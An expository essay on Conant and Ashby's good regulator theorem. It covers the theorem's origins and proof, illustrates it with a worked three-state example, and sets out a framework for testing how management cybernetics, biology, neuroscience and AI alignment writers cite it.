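# How the good regulator theorem has been cited in management cybernetics, biology, neuroscience and AI alignment

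## Where the theorem came from and who cites it

The good regulator theorem is a result in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. It comes from Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), published in the first volume of the *International Journal of Systems Science*. They define a regulator as anything that works to keep an outcome steady despite disturbances, such as an airport control tower or the part of a cow's brain that controls its blood temperature. They proved that, among the regulators that make the outcome as predictable as possible, the simplest one's action is a function of the system's state, meaning that it takes exactly one action for each state. The title is broader than this result, and later writers have often quoted only the title.

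### Ashby, Conant and the Illinois laboratory

Ashby (1903–1972) was an English psychiatrist who spent some thirty years in hospitals and research posts. He at first regarded his theorizing as a private hobby, and he kept a journal of it for more than four decades, filling 7,189 pages. In 1948 he built the homeostat, a machine that returned to equilibrium after a disturbance by searching at random among its own settings. In his books *Design for a Brain* (1952) and *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he tried to explain adaptation, memory and foresight in purely mechanical terms.

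In 1960 Ashby moved to the University of Illinois at Urbana, where he joined the Biological Computer Laboratory. Heinz von Foerster, a professor of electrical engineering, had founded it two years earlier to study how organisms process information and to build machines that worked in similar ways. Conant worked in the department of information engineering on the university's Chicago campus. He had been writing about regulation since at least 1968, the date of his technical report *Information transfer in complex systems, with applications to regulation*. The US Air Force paid for part of the joint work. The journal received the manuscript in June 1970, and Ashby retired that August.

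By then people were already building models of many systems they hoped to control. Conant and Ashby mention the air traffic around New York, the hormones of pregnant sheep and the flow of money between banks. But the builders could only hope that a model would help, and a sceptical sponsor could always reply that some other method was better and the model a waste of time. So Conant and Ashby asked whether regulating a system requires making a model of it.

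Conant and Ashby had two audiences in mind. One was the designer of a regulator, such as one for airport traffic, who starts by modelling the flows around the airport and has a "nagging fear" that someone will later judge the work useless. If a model is necessary, the designer no longer has to worry about this or wonder where to begin.

The other audience was neurophysiologists. Many people had suggested that the brain works by building models of its surroundings but, as far as Conant and Ashby knew, only as a possibility. A proof would show that the brain must do this and give experimenters something definite to look for. Conant and Ashby compared the brain with the heart. Two centuries earlier, they wrote, people assumed that whatever the heart did was the right way to pump, whereas a modern hydraulic engineer knows what a pump ought to do and can measure how efficiently the heart does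 it. They wanted a similar standard for the brain, and called the result a "theoretical neurology". In their closing lines, they wrote confidently, "There can no longer be question about whether the brain models its environment".

### Regulation and its parts

Conant and Ashby had to define regulation before they could prove anything about it. They borrowed a scheme from Gerd Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950), which distinguishes five variables by the role each plays. They illustrated these variables first with an airport and then with a hunter who fires at a passing pheasant.

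| Variable | Part it plays | Airport | Hunter and pheasant |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | disturbance | snow, varying demand, mechanical emergencies | angle of the bird, posture of the hunter, wind, light |
| S | system | positions of aircraft, fuel left in their tanks | dynamics of bird and gun |
| R | regulator | events in the control tower | variables in the hunter's brain |
| Z | outcome | everything that may happen at the airport, good or bad | hits and misses |
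| G | the good outcomes within Z | the good events only | hits |

In this example, the disturbance is snow. It acts on the system, the air traffic, by keeping aircraft circling while their fuel runs down. It also reaches the regulator, the control tower, directly or indirectly, and the tower diverts some flights. The tower's action and the state of the traffic together determine the outcome.

Let φ be the rule that takes a disturbance d to a state of the system, ρ the rule that takes d to an action of the regulator, and ψ the rule that takes an action and a state to an outcome. Then R is a good regulator for the goal G if ψ(ρ(d), φ(d)) lies in G for every d. The hunter is a good regulator if the shot hits regardless of the bird's movement, the wind and the light. The variables need not be continuous, nor the rules linear, and Conant and Ashby point out that the definition also covers regulators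 with memory, provided one defines the sets suitably.

### Variety, entropy and information

Ashby's earlier law of requisite variety holds that a regulator needs enough different responses to offset the different disturbances it meets. He used *variety* to mean the number of distinguishable states a thing can take. Suppose there are eight possible disturbances, and each leads to a different outcome under any one fixed response. A regulator with one response leaves all eight outcomes possible. With two responses, it can at best pair the disturbances so that both in a pair lead to the same outcome, which leaves four outcomes. It needs at least eight responses to hold the outcome to one. Measured in logarithms to base 2, the disturbances have three units of variety, and a regulator with two responses can remove one.

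The law concerns how many different responses a regulator has. Having enough variety is necessary for success but does not guarantee it, because a regulator with eight responses still fails if it uses them at the wrong times.

Ashby put the same idea another way in his 1956 book, in a passage reprinted in the blog post *Cybernetics Regulation In Biological Systems Selection 7* (2019). A regulator's job is to keep variety in the disturbance from reaching the variable that matters. He imagined a buyer who tests two water baths for a day against similar disturbances and compares their temperature records. The better bath is the one whose record shows less about the disturbances, because good regulation blocks communication from the disturbance to the outcome.

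Variety counts possibilities and ignores how often each one happens. Claude Shannon's entropy takes the frequencies into account. For an outcome Z it is

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of each outcome z and the sum runs over all of them. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A fair die, with six equally likely faces, has log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. Bias lowers the figure: a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. Roughly, entropy is the number of yes-or-no questions one would need, on average, to find out what happened.

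Conant and Ashby considered three measures of a regulator's success: whether every outcome falls within the goal set G, as Sommerhoff used; whether the root-mean-square deviation is small, where the outcome is a number; and whether H(Z) is small. They chose the third because it also works for outcomes that an observer can sort into kinds but cannot measure, such as the species of fish in a trawl net. For the rest of the article, successful regulation means that H(Z) is as low as it can be.

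With that choice, the definition no longer includes G. A die that always lands on one and a die that always lands on six both have zero entropy, whichever face the gambler has bet on.

The link between entropy and modelling came from Conant's earlier work. *The Information Transfer Required in Regulatory Processes* (Conant, 1969) tied regulation to the information a regulator shares with the system it works against, which Conant called its opponent. This shared information is measured by mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. A hunter who swings the gun with eyes shut can hit the bird only by luck, because the swing and the bird's path share no information.

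Conant also distinguished two ways in which a regulator can get its information. An error-controlled regulator acts on a deviation after it has appeared, so its information about the disturbance has already passed through the system. A cause-controlled regulator acts on the disturbance before it takes effect. The 1970 article illustrates the difference with a cow. When the cow's blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. But when ice-cold air is driven past the cow, a sensitive thermometer in its brain shows the temperature rising without first falling, because the skin has sensed the cold and the nervous system has already reacted. The error-controlled response to cooled blood serves only as a reserve.

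According to Conant's analysis, error control can never reduce the entropy of the outcome to zero, because some deviation must occur before there is anything to correct. Cause control can be perfect in principle, but channel capacity, the rate at which the regulator can take in information, limits it. Conant and Ashby thought error control "primitive and demonstrably inferior" and wrote the rest of their article about cause control, though they added that much of it applied to both. The 1969 results had suggested to them that modelling might be a necessary part of regulation, and they tried to settle the question with the theorem.

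### How far the paper has travelled

In 2021 a commenter on the forum LessWrong counted 1,317 citations of the theorem, and the number has since passed 1,700. The commenter complained that people were using the theorem to support sweeping claims about how to organise society or build an ethical superintelligence. The comment appears under *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), a post in which John Wentworth, who writes on AI alignment, tried to repair the result.

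Such figures depend heavily on the database. Rankless' *W. Ross Ashby*, a profile based on the open bibliographic database OpenAlex, lists about 1,200 citations for 37 papers combined, fewer than the LessWrong commenter found for the good regulator paper alone. Its breakdown by subject is also a poor guide to who reads the theorem. Electroconvulsive therapy ranks first among the topics of papers that cite Ashby. That makes some sense for a psychiatrist, but the profile also lists Natalie Riblet and Brian Shiner, psychiatric researchers of this century, as his co-authors, so it has probably merged the records of different people.

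The anthology *Facets of Systems Science* reprinted the paper in 1991. In 1994 the control engineer Pieter Eykhoff reused its full title, *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, for his own article in a journal of modelling and control. Cyberneticians also put the theorem in their dictionaries. Klaus Krippendorff's definition, which appears in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Regulatory Models*, presents it as a stronger version of requisite variety. Besides having enough responses, the regulator must "be or have" a homomorphic representation of the system, which preserves the system's structure but may merge some of its elements. The entry also adds a word to the paper's title, so that a regulator must "be (contain)" a model. Many later citations say that a regulator contains a model, which is a different claim from saying that it is one.

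More recently the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems, republished the paper in its collection *Foundational Papers in Complexity Science*. In the accompanying essay, *Requisite Complexity*, the physicist James Crutchfield rereads the 1970 article in light of nonlinear dynamics, information theory and computational mechanics. Researchers in computational mechanics, his own field, look for the smallest machine that can predict a process as well as possible. He treats the study of complex systems as a revival and extension of the cybernetics of Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named the subject. He gives chaos and self-organisation as examples of what makes prediction and design hard.

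In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) trace the theorem's influence outside cybernetics to control theory, cognitive science and an information-theoretic definition of meaning. They also note that artificial life, the study of lifelike behaviour in simulations and robots, owes a great deal to Ashby too, but that its researchers have built many agents that do their tasks with no apparent model inside. Those agents seem at odds with the theorem.

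Machine-learning researchers also know the paper. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) calls its spirit "inspirational for many", but doubts that the theorem has much immediate use for neural networks. According to *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of the view that minds are computations, defenders of machine consciousness sometimes use the theorem to argue that a machine has an internal model, then infer from the model that the machine has some form of experience.

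Five communities cite the theorem, and in each case the claim may match what Conant and Ashby proved, need a stronger reading of it, or rest on a different result. In management cybernetics, which Stafford Beer founded, the question is whether managers must have a model of the organisation they run, and whether they can manage only as well as that model allows. Systems biologists ask whether a cell that holds some quantity steady must contain a counterpart of the disturbance. In neuroscience, the question is whether the theorem shows that the brain must represent its surroundings, as Conant and Ashby claimed. Writers on the free energy principle, Karl Friston's account of how living things persist by keeping their sensory states unsurprising, go further and treat the organism itself as a model of its environment, so readers need to know what "model" means there. In AI alignment, the question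 is whether a sufficiently capable agent must contain a world model, meaning information from which one could predict how its environment behaves, even if nobody designed it to have one.

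## What Conant and Ashby proved, with a worked example

The theorem is one sentence in a nine-page article. Conant and Ashby call the system under regulation the *reguland*, and they call a regulator *optimal* if it minimises H(Z). They claim that the simplest optimal regulator's events R depend on the reguland's events S through a mapping h: S → R, which gives one action for each state.

Readers have struggled to find even this much in the article. In a 2016 blog post called *The Internal Model Principle*, the mathematical physicist John Baez complained that Conant and Ashby used basic notation in nonstandard ways and never clearly stated their hypotheses or their conclusion, so he offered his own guess at the core of the theorem. Alfred Harwood, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, later looked for a better account. He found nothing in control theory textbooks. A StackExchange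 question asking for a rigorous proof had gone unanswered for five years, and a primer by Daniel Scholten ran to 44 pages, the first 15 on mappings and conditional probability. Harwood then wrote *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024).

As Harwood states the theorem, if a regulator minimises H(Z) and has no needless randomness, its action is a deterministic function of S. Wentworth had read the paper the same way in a 2021 post, where he tried to repair the theorem. Harwood and Wentworth both think the 1970 paper's title is misleading.

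### The set-up

Conant and Ashby start with a set of system states, a set of regulator actions and a set of outcomes. A fixed rule, Z = ψ(R, S), gives the outcome Z for each pair of action R and state S. A fixed distribution p(S) gives the frequency of each state.

For the purposes of the proof, a regulator is just a table of conditional probabilities, p(R|S), which lists the chance of each action in each state. The table may put all the probability on one action or spread it over several. Together with p(S) and ψ, it settles how often each outcome occurs:

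p(z) = Σ p(s) p(r|s), summed over every pair (r, s) for which ψ(r, s) = z.

Since p(S) and ψ are fixed, only p(R|S) can vary. The optimal regulators are the tables p(R|S) that give the lowest H(Z), and at least one always exists when there are finitely many states and actions. The proof does not use the disturbance D or the set of good outcomes G.

This example, modelled on one in Harwood's explainer, has three equally likely states, three actions and three outcomes. Each cell of the table gives the outcome ψ(r, s).

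| State | r1 | r2 | r3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | z1 | z1 | z2 |
| s2 | z2 | z1 | z3 |
| s3 | z3 | z1 | z1 |

Here are four regulators for this system. The last column gives the mutual information between action and state.

| Regulator | Action in s1 | Action in s2 | Action in s3 | H(Z), bits | Mapping from S to R? | Information about the state, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | r2 | r2 | r2 | 0 | yes | 0 |
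| B | r1 | r2 | r3 | 0 | yes | 1.58 |
| C | r1 or r2, by coin toss | r2 | r2 | 0 | no | 0.32 |
| D | r1 or r3, by coin toss | r2 | r2 | 0.65 | no | 0.92 |

A, B and C produce z1 every time, so their outcome entropy is zero. D produces z1 in s2 and s3, which make up two thirds of the cases. In s1 its coin toss leads to z1 half the time and to z2 the other half. So z1 has probability 5/6 and z2 has probability 1/6, and

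H(Z) = (5/6) log₂(6/5) + (1/6) log₂ 6 ≈ 0.65 bits.

### The lemma

The main step in the proof is a lemma: in any given state, all the actions an optimal regulator takes with positive probability lead to the same outcome. D violates this because in s1 it sometimes takes r1, which leads to z1, and sometimes r3, which leads to z2.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that some optimal regulator, in some state s, takes one action that leads to z_a and another that leads to a different outcome z_b, each with positive probability. Let a and b be the total probabilities of z_a and z_b over all the states, with the outcomes labelled so that a is at least as large as b.

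Now change the regulator in state s only. Let it take the action leading to z_a a little more often and the action leading to z_b a little less often, so that a small probability δ moves from z_b to z_a. Every other outcome keeps its probability. Only two terms of the entropy change, and differentiating them gives

dH/dδ = log₂[(b − δ)/(a + δ)].

For any positive δ, the numerator is smaller than the denominator, so the logarithm is negative and the entropy falls. The altered regulator therefore does better than the original, which cannot have been optimal.

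Conant and Ashby skip the calculus and appeal to a "useful and fundamental" property of entropy, that making two probabilities more unequal always lowers it. Harwood gives a way to see why. Treat the whole distribution as a mixture. With probability λ = a + b the outcome is one of the pair z_a and z_b, and otherwise it is one of the rest. Then

H(Z) = λH(Z′) + (1 − λ)H(Y) + g(λ),

where Z′ is the outcome given that it falls in the pair, Y is the outcome given that it does not, and g(λ) is the entropy of a coin with bias λ. Moving probability between z_a and z_b leaves λ and Y alone. It changes only Z′, which is a two-sided coin, and a coin's entropy falls as its bias grows.

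For D, z1 is the more common outcome, so D should use r1 instead of r3 in s1. If D uses r3 in a quarter of the s1 cases instead of half, H(Z) falls from 0.65 to about 0.41 bits. If it never uses r3, H(Z) falls to zero.

The comparison uses the totals a and b, which depend on the outcomes in every state. D should prefer z1 in s1 only because s2 and s3 already produce z1. If those states produced z2 instead, the same reasoning would favour r3, even if z2 were disastrous.

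### From the lemma to the theorem

An optimal regulator can still be random. In s1, C picks r1 or r2 by coin toss, but both lead to z1, so C satisfies the lemma.

The last step removes this leftover randomness. For each state, Conant and Ashby pick one of the actions that the optimal regulator takes with positive probability and have the regulator take it every time. By the lemma, the outcome in that state stays the same, so p(Z) doesn't change and H(Z) is still minimal. The table p(R|S) now contains only ones and zeros, which makes it a mapping from S to R. They call the resulting regulator the simplest optimal one "in an obvious sense". For C, keeping r2 gives A, while keeping r1 gives a regulator that takes r1 in s1 and r2 elsewhere.

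Being a function of the system's state is neither necessary nor sufficient for a regulator to be optimal. Of the 27 possible mappings from three states to three actions, only four reach zero entropy. The regulator that always takes r1 is a mapping, but its three outcomes are equally likely, so it leaves 1.58 bits of entropy, which is more than D leaves. C is optimal even though it is not a mapping.

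A and B both satisfy the theorem, but their actions carry very different amounts of information about the state. B takes a different action in each state, so its action identifies the state exactly and carries log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits. A takes the same action in every state, so its action carries no information. More information also doesn't go with better regulation in this example. D's action always reveals whether the state is s1, which makes it more informative than A's or C's, yet D is the only one of the four that fails.

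Thobani gives a more everyday example in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*. A golfer has to putt a ball into a hole whose position varies, and can hold the putter at any angle between 60 and 120 degrees. The ground slopes so that the ball always rolls in. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is therefore a good regulator, and its angle is a constant function of the hole's position. But the angle does not model the hole's position or anything else.

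Every regulator succeeds in the golf case, so one might say it involves no regulation at all. A is harder to dismiss this way, because a regulator that always chooses r1 or r3 fails badly. Always choosing r2 succeeds because r2 happens to suit every state.

Without r2, each remaining action leads to a different outcome in each of the three states, so no constant action is optimal. Ashby's law of requisite variety describes this situation, in which two actions can at best reduce three outcomes to two. Of the eight remaining mappings, the two constant ones leave 1.58 bits of entropy. The other six all reach the new minimum of about 0.92 bits, and in each of them the action carries about 0.92 bits of information about the state. The theorem holds with or without r2, but whether an optimal regulator's action must reflect the state depends on ψ, the rule for outcomes.

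### What the proof assumes

Conant and Ashby's most demanding assumption is that the regulator can respond differently to every state, which amounts to full knowledge of S. They make this assumption implicitly, by allowing the regulator any table p(R|S). The lemma's proof depends on it because the proof changes the regulator's behaviour in one state and keeps it the same in all the others. A regulator that could not tell s1 from s2 would have to change its behaviour in both.

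In a follow-up post, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Harwood gives the example of a system whose state is a string of ten bits. If the regulator can observe only the first five, the 1970 theorem does not apply. Harwood's extension and Wentworth's repair both handle such cases by making the regulator's action depend on what it can observe.

The rule ψ must also be deterministic. If the same action in the same state could lead to either z1 or z2, no regulator could guarantee one outcome per state, and the lemma as stated would be false. Harwood's extension also covers this case, by requiring that the actions lead to the same distribution of outcomes.

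The theorem also requires p(S) to exist and stay fixed. It holds for any fixed distribution, but the best mapping may differ between distributions. Suppose that s1 always leads to z1, that s2 always leads to z2, and that in s3 the regulator can bring about either. If the three states have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the regulator should choose z1 in s3, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits, whereas z2 would give 1 bit. If s1 and s2 swap probabilities, it should choose z2.

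Conant and Ashby also assume that all optimal regulators give the same p(Z). They admit that very different distributions can share the minimum entropy, but write that allowing for this would complicate the proof without changing anything essential. The assumption fails in the example without r2, where some of the six optimal mappings produce mostly z1, some mostly z2 and some mostly z3. But Conant and Ashby are right that this changes nothing essential, because the lemma compares an optimal regulator only with altered versions of itself. Harwood also finds the assumption unnecessary.

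In the proof, "simplest" means only "without needless randomness". Thobani expresses this in terms of entropy, so that a regulator is simplest when it has the lowest H(R|S), the uncertainty about the action that remains once one knows the state. This averages a third of a bit for C and is zero for A and B. Thobani doubts that a designer would care about simplicity in this sense, because a regulator without noise may take more work to build than one with some.

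An engineer would surely call A simpler than B, since A needs no sensor and has only one action, but H(R|S) is zero for both. If Conant and Ashby had measured simplicity by the variety of the regulator's actions, the theorem would have selected A, the regulator least like a model.

Using H(Z) to measure success counts a reliably bad outcome as a success, but this does not affect the logic of the proof. A reviewer of Thobani's paper suggested, as a charitable reading, that Conant and Ashby thought the hard part of regulation was keeping the outcome within a narrow range, and that where the range should lie was more a matter of choice.

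### The comments that follow the proof

Conant and Ashby add four comments. In the first, they concede that not all optimal regulators are models of their regulands. The exceptions, which include C, are all just as successful as the simplest regulators but "unnecessarily complex".

Virgo and colleagues write that the theorem covers only some good regulators, which contradicts the title of Conant and Ashby's article, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." They credit Baez and Wentworth with having noticed this earlier. Thobani is more cautious still, saying that if a good regulator exists, the proof guarantees that some good regulator is a function of S, but not that all of them are.

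Conant and Ashby also comment that anyone looking for the best regulator need consider only the mappings from S to R. This is the theorem's most practical consequence, and it follows directly from the proof. In the example, it reduces the search from infinitely many probability tables to 27 mappings, few enough to check by hand. But the searcher still has to know ψ or try the mappings out to find the four that work.

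Conant and Ashby then turn to how the regulator gets its information. Since the proof never mentions the inputs to R and S, they argue, the theorem applies equally well to cause-controlled and error-controlled regulation. They claim a stronger kind of modelling for cause control. There the regulator and the system receive the same disturbance d, so the theorem ties the regulator's action ρ(d) to the system's state φ(d):

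ρ(d) = h(φ(d)) for every d.

So two separate devices respond to a common input, and you can work out the regulator's response from the system's. This is at least a little like a model railway running to the same timetable as the real one. Under error control, by contrast, the regulator reacts to S, so its action is a function of S whenever it reacts without randomness, even if it regulates very badly.

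The theorem also probably does not cover error control as fully as Conant and Ashby suggest. A regulator that detects a deviation only after it has begun is responding to an earlier state of the system, so it cannot implement every possible table p(R|S) for the present state. An ordinary room thermostat also senses the room's temperature, which is the outcome Z, but the proof allows no path from Z back to R.

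A reader who commented on Harwood's follow-up objected that the set-up leaves out time and that the regulator is "working in the dark" because it never learns the outcome. The reader asked for one practical system that fits the set-up. Harwood replied that it was a toy model, and that one could picture the same situation repeating at every time step, with no memory of the step before. For continuous systems, Harwood recommended the internal model principle, a later result in control theory.

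In the remaining comment, Conant and Ashby relax the assumption that p(S) is fixed. If the statistics of the system drift slowly, the theorem holds over any period in which they are nearly constant, and the mapping h changes from one period to the next. They conclude that a time-varying reguland needs a time-varying model. Their theorem describes optimal behaviour, and they do not explain how the regulator would detect a change in p(S) or learn the new mapping.

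### The sense in which the regulator is a model

The claim in the title depends on what counts as a model, and Conant and Ashby acknowledge how much freedom they had in defining one. They start with a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral at about one hundredth of full size, which is plainly a model. They then move by small steps to a relief model of Switzerland with exaggerated heights, a map drawn on Mercator's projection, and a subway map on which only the connections are accurate. They find no natural boundary in this series between models and other things.

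Conant and Ashby hoped that the mathematical idea of isomorphism would settle what "model" means, but they found that it had as many definitions as "model" did. They wrote that it might therefore seem possible to make practically any assertion true, "such as that in our title", by adjusting the definitions. But they believed that one case was worth singling out. In their sense, a regulator is a model of its system if its actions are the system's actions "as seen through a mapping h".

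This is a weak condition, and Conant and Ashby also quote a stronger definition of homomorphism for machines, meaning devices with inputs, outputs and internal states that change over time. If one machine is a homomorphic image of another under that definition, letting the original change state and then translating its new state must give the same result as translating its old state and then letting the image change. As Virgo and colleagues describe the intuition behind such definitions, a controller behaves like a coarser version of the thing it controls and can therefore predict it. In the theorem, however, S is a single draw from p(S), so there is no next state to predict.

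Conant and Ashby claim more in the article's abstract than the theorem establishes. They write that a regulator that is both as successful and as simple as possible must be "isomorphic" with the system, which requires a one-to-one mapping. B's mapping is one-to-one, but A's is not, because it merges all three states into a single action, and A still satisfies every condition of the theorem.

Harwood does not think a constant regulator like A can sensibly be called a model of the system. At most, Harwood says, a regulator might need to be a function of S in order to model it, and even that is a generous reading. Harwood prefers to see the theorem as a neat result about random variables and entropy.

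The theorem is also only about behaviour, as Harwood stresses in the follow-up post. The proof describes a regulator only by its table p(R|S), which relates states to actions and leaves out how the regulator gets from one to the other. An engineer could build B as three wires, each running from a sensor for one state to a switch for one action. B could also be a computer that simulates the system in detail, predicts the result of each action and picks accordingly. Both machines would have the same table, so they count as the same regulator under the theorem.

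## How to test a claim that cites the theorem

Three wires and a simulating computer can be the same regulator under the theorem, so the 1970 proof alone can't show that a brain, a firm or a machine resembles the computer. People have nonetheless used the theorem's name for at least five different claims.

| Claim | What it amounts to | What one would have to add to the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Function claim | The simplest optimal regulator's action is a function of the system's state | nothing |
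| Title claim | Every good regulator of a system is a model of that system | an argument covering regulators that are random or merely good, and a reason to call any function a model |
| Internal-model claim | Every good regulator has inside it states that represent the system's variables or workings | facts about the regulator's insides, and a definition of "represent" |
| Model-building claim | A designer can reach good regulation only by building or learning a model, and so should begin with one | an account of how regulators come about that rules out every other route |
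| Quality claim | Regulation can be only as good as the regulator's model | a measure of how good a model is, and a proof that it limits success |

The claims run roughly from weakest to strongest, but a stronger claim doesn't always imply the weaker ones. The internal-model claim is about what a regulator contains, and the model-building claim is about how the regulator came to exist, so either could be true without the other.

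### Cases that tell the claims apart

Regulator C from the worked example, which tosses a coin between two equally good actions, shows that the title claim differs from the function claim. It is optimal, but its action is not a function of the state, so the title claim would be false even if every function counted as a model. Regulators that are good but not optimal can depart further from being a function of the state. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a thermostat that counts as good if it keeps the room between 19 and 25 °C. If such a thermostat tossed a coin each morning to decide whether to hold the room at 20 or 22 °C, it would always stay within that range, but its action would depend on the coin as well as the weather.

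In *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth separates the title claim from the internal-model claim by imagining a regulator that takes in the system's state, S, and returns it unchanged. The output is a perfect copy of the state, but the regulator has inferred nothing. According to Wentworth, the 1970 proof shows at most that a noise-free optimal regulator is *equivalent* to one that first reconstructs the state and then acts on it.

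Thobani gives the example of a bicycle with suspension riding over rough ground. The length of the spring is a one-to-one function of the height of the ground under the front wheel, so the spring would count as a model of the ground even if the mapping had to preserve all the information. But the bicycle does not use the spring's length to predict anything. Nobody could run the spring offline to find out about the next bump either, because it carries information about the ground only while the ground is pushing on it. Thobani holds that a genuine model has to make predictions that some agent can use.

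Virgo and colleagues proved a theorem that comes closer to the internal-model claim, using a different idea of a model. They treat the regulator and its environment as two machines that affect each other step by step. The regulator is good if there is a set of acceptable joint states that the pair never leaves once inside. An observer can then interpret each internal state of the regulator as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in that set. These beliefs update consistently as sensor readings come in.

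Every good regulator, even a doorstop, can therefore be interpreted as having a model. Virgo and colleagues accept that the doorstop's model is trivial, because a doorstop has only one state and so its "belief" never changes. They also don't conclude that designers should start by building a model, since someone can make a good doorstop without modelling the door.

The model-building claim can fail even when a regulator has an internal model. A tinkerer could load random programs into a controller and keep whichever one gives the steadiest outcome. The winning program might simulate the system in detail, even though the tinkerer never set out to model anything. The reverse is also common. Engineers model a room to choose a heater and decide where to put the sensor, then install a thermostat that contains no such model. Thobani found a version of the model-building claim in Atkeson's 2020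 advice to graduate students in robotics, which cites the theorem as showing that learning an optimal policy entails learning a model.

The quality claim can be tested with a case in which the model is bad but the regulation is good. Suppose the regulator in the worked example is a computer with a table of what each action does in each state. The table is right about r2 but wrong about r1 and r3. It lists z3 as the outcome of both in s1, lists z2 as the outcome of both in s3, and swaps their outcomes in s2. According to this table, the only way to get the same outcome every time is to always choose r2, so the computer does that. Six of the table's nine entries are wrong, but the computer still brings H(Z) to zero, because errors in a model affect regulation only if they change what the regulator does.

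*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) makes a more serious attempt at something like the quality claim. It measures success by how much the regulator shortens the shortest computer program that could reproduce the record of outcomes. Ruffini proves that the greater this reduction, the more likely it is that the world and the regulator share a lot of information, but this does not limit what a regulator with a poor model can achieve.

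### The questions

To test a citation, one can ask five questions in order:

1. What are S, R and Z, and what counts as success?
2. Does the regulator see the system's state, or only the error?
3. Is it optimal and free of needless randomness, or merely good?
4. What does "model" mean in the citing sentence?
5. Would the argument survive if one removed the citation?

Many citations have an immediate problem, because the author never says which outcome the regulator is supposed to steady. The theorem also counts a regulator as successful if it reliably produces a bad outcome. A commenter under *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* gave the example of a regulator that lets a city's streets fill with garbage, because fighting the garbage would only sometimes work and so make the outcome less certain.

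If an author uses "good" to mean successful at reaching a goal, the claim needs a different proof, which is easy. If every action the regulator takes in a given state leads to a good outcome, it can always take the same one of those actions in that state and do just as well. Its action is then a function of the state. The proof still shows only this, and only for some good regulators.

The 1970 proof requires the regulator to see the whole of S. A researcher on AI law once tried to apply the theorem to European regulation of AI, and concluded that lawmakers would probably fail its standard for a good regulator because they cannot see the true state of AI development. But the theorem doesn't apply to a regulator that cannot see all of S, so it implies nothing about whether the regulation is good or bad. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* covers a regulator that sees part of the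 state, so it is the better paper to cite in such a case.

Few real regulators are known to be optimal, and the theorem does not cover near-optimal ones. Regulator D failed because in s1 it chose r3 half the time. If it chose r3 in only 1% of s1 cases, H(Z) would be about 0.03 bits. Most engineers would then call D a good regulator, but its action would still not be a function of the state.

A work can cite the theorem but use "model" in a different sense from the theorem's. Thobani compares two works that rely on the theorem. Piantadosi (2021) means an isomorphism, in which the model's changes over time mirror the system's. Seligman and colleagues (2013) mean a representation that the brain can use to simulate possible futures. The mapping h in the proof doesn't describe change over time or simulate anything, so both works need a stronger result than the theorem.

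### The verdicts

A citation *matches the theorem* if the author makes the function claim about a regulator that satisfies the proof's assumptions. An engineer whose controller measures the whole state could properly cite Conant and Ashby to justify searching only among deterministic controllers.

A claim *matches once narrowed* if the author could add the missing qualifications without damaging the argument. For example, the author might be able to change "Every good regulator is a model" to "some optimal regulator's action is a function of the state" without changing the rest of the paper.

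Sometimes the argument *needs a stronger reading that another result supports*. In control theory, the obvious candidate is the internal model principle. Wonham (2018) proves a version of it under four conditions: internal stability, perfect regulation, error feedback and a requirement that the controller can detect the source of the disturbance. Another candidate is Wentworth's repair, which makes the regulator store information before it knows what task it will face. But the argument's author has to show that the other result's conditions hold in this case. Otherwise the argument *needs a stronger reading that nothing cited supports*.

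Finally, a citation is *decorative* if the argument does not depend on it. A commenter on Wentworth's post recalled Frith and Metzinger's argument about why people punish themselves. In this argument, someone who wants to avoid punishment is in effect trying to regulate society's behaviour, so they must internalise a model of what society wants, and that model then starts to regulate them. Frith and Metzinger cited the theorem to support the claim that the person must internalise a model. The commenter thought the mathematics had little bearing on the argument, and that some form of it was plausible anyway.

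All of these are verdicts on the citation. A claim that nothing cited supports may still be true.

### The 1970 paper under its own test

Conant and Ashby were the first to overstate their theorem, by leaving out its qualifications in parts of their article. They warn in the introduction that "some qualifications are essential" to the conclusion in the title, and in their comments on the proof they state the main one, that some optimal regulators are not models.

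| Passage | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem: the simplest optimal regulator's events "are related to the events S by a mapping" | function claim | matches |
| The title | title claim | matches once narrowed |
| The abstract: the regulator "must be isomorphic with the system being regulated" | title claim, with a one-to-one mapping | stronger reading, unsupported |
| The abstract: "Making a model is thus necessary" | model-building claim | stronger reading, unsupported |
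| The discussion: "a sufficiently similar model must have been built" | model-building claim, with a hint of the quality claim | stronger reading, unsupported |
| The last sentence, on whether the brain models its environment: "it must" | internal-model claim | stronger reading, unsupported |

Regulator A is the counterexample to the isomorphism claim. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* accurately describes the isomorphism as Conant and Ashby's interpretation of what they proved.

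In the discussion, Conant and Ashby write that the theorem changes model-making "from optional to compulsory", but they add that the model need not be explicit and may have "simply developed as the regulator was improved". If any process that ends in a good regulator counts as making a model, then model-making is compulsory by definition, and the claim doesn't help a designer decide how to begin. If model-making means what designers ordinarily do, such as writing down the flows of traffic around an airport, then the proof does not show that it is needed, because the proof compares finished tables of probabilities and leaves out how anyone arrived at them.

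The claim about the brain becomes less qualified as the paper goes on. In the paper's abstract, the brain must form models "so far as it is to be successful and efficient", and must do so "in learning", which the proof does not cover. Near the end, any regulator must model what it regulates "if it conforms to the qualifications given", and the last sentence states no condition.

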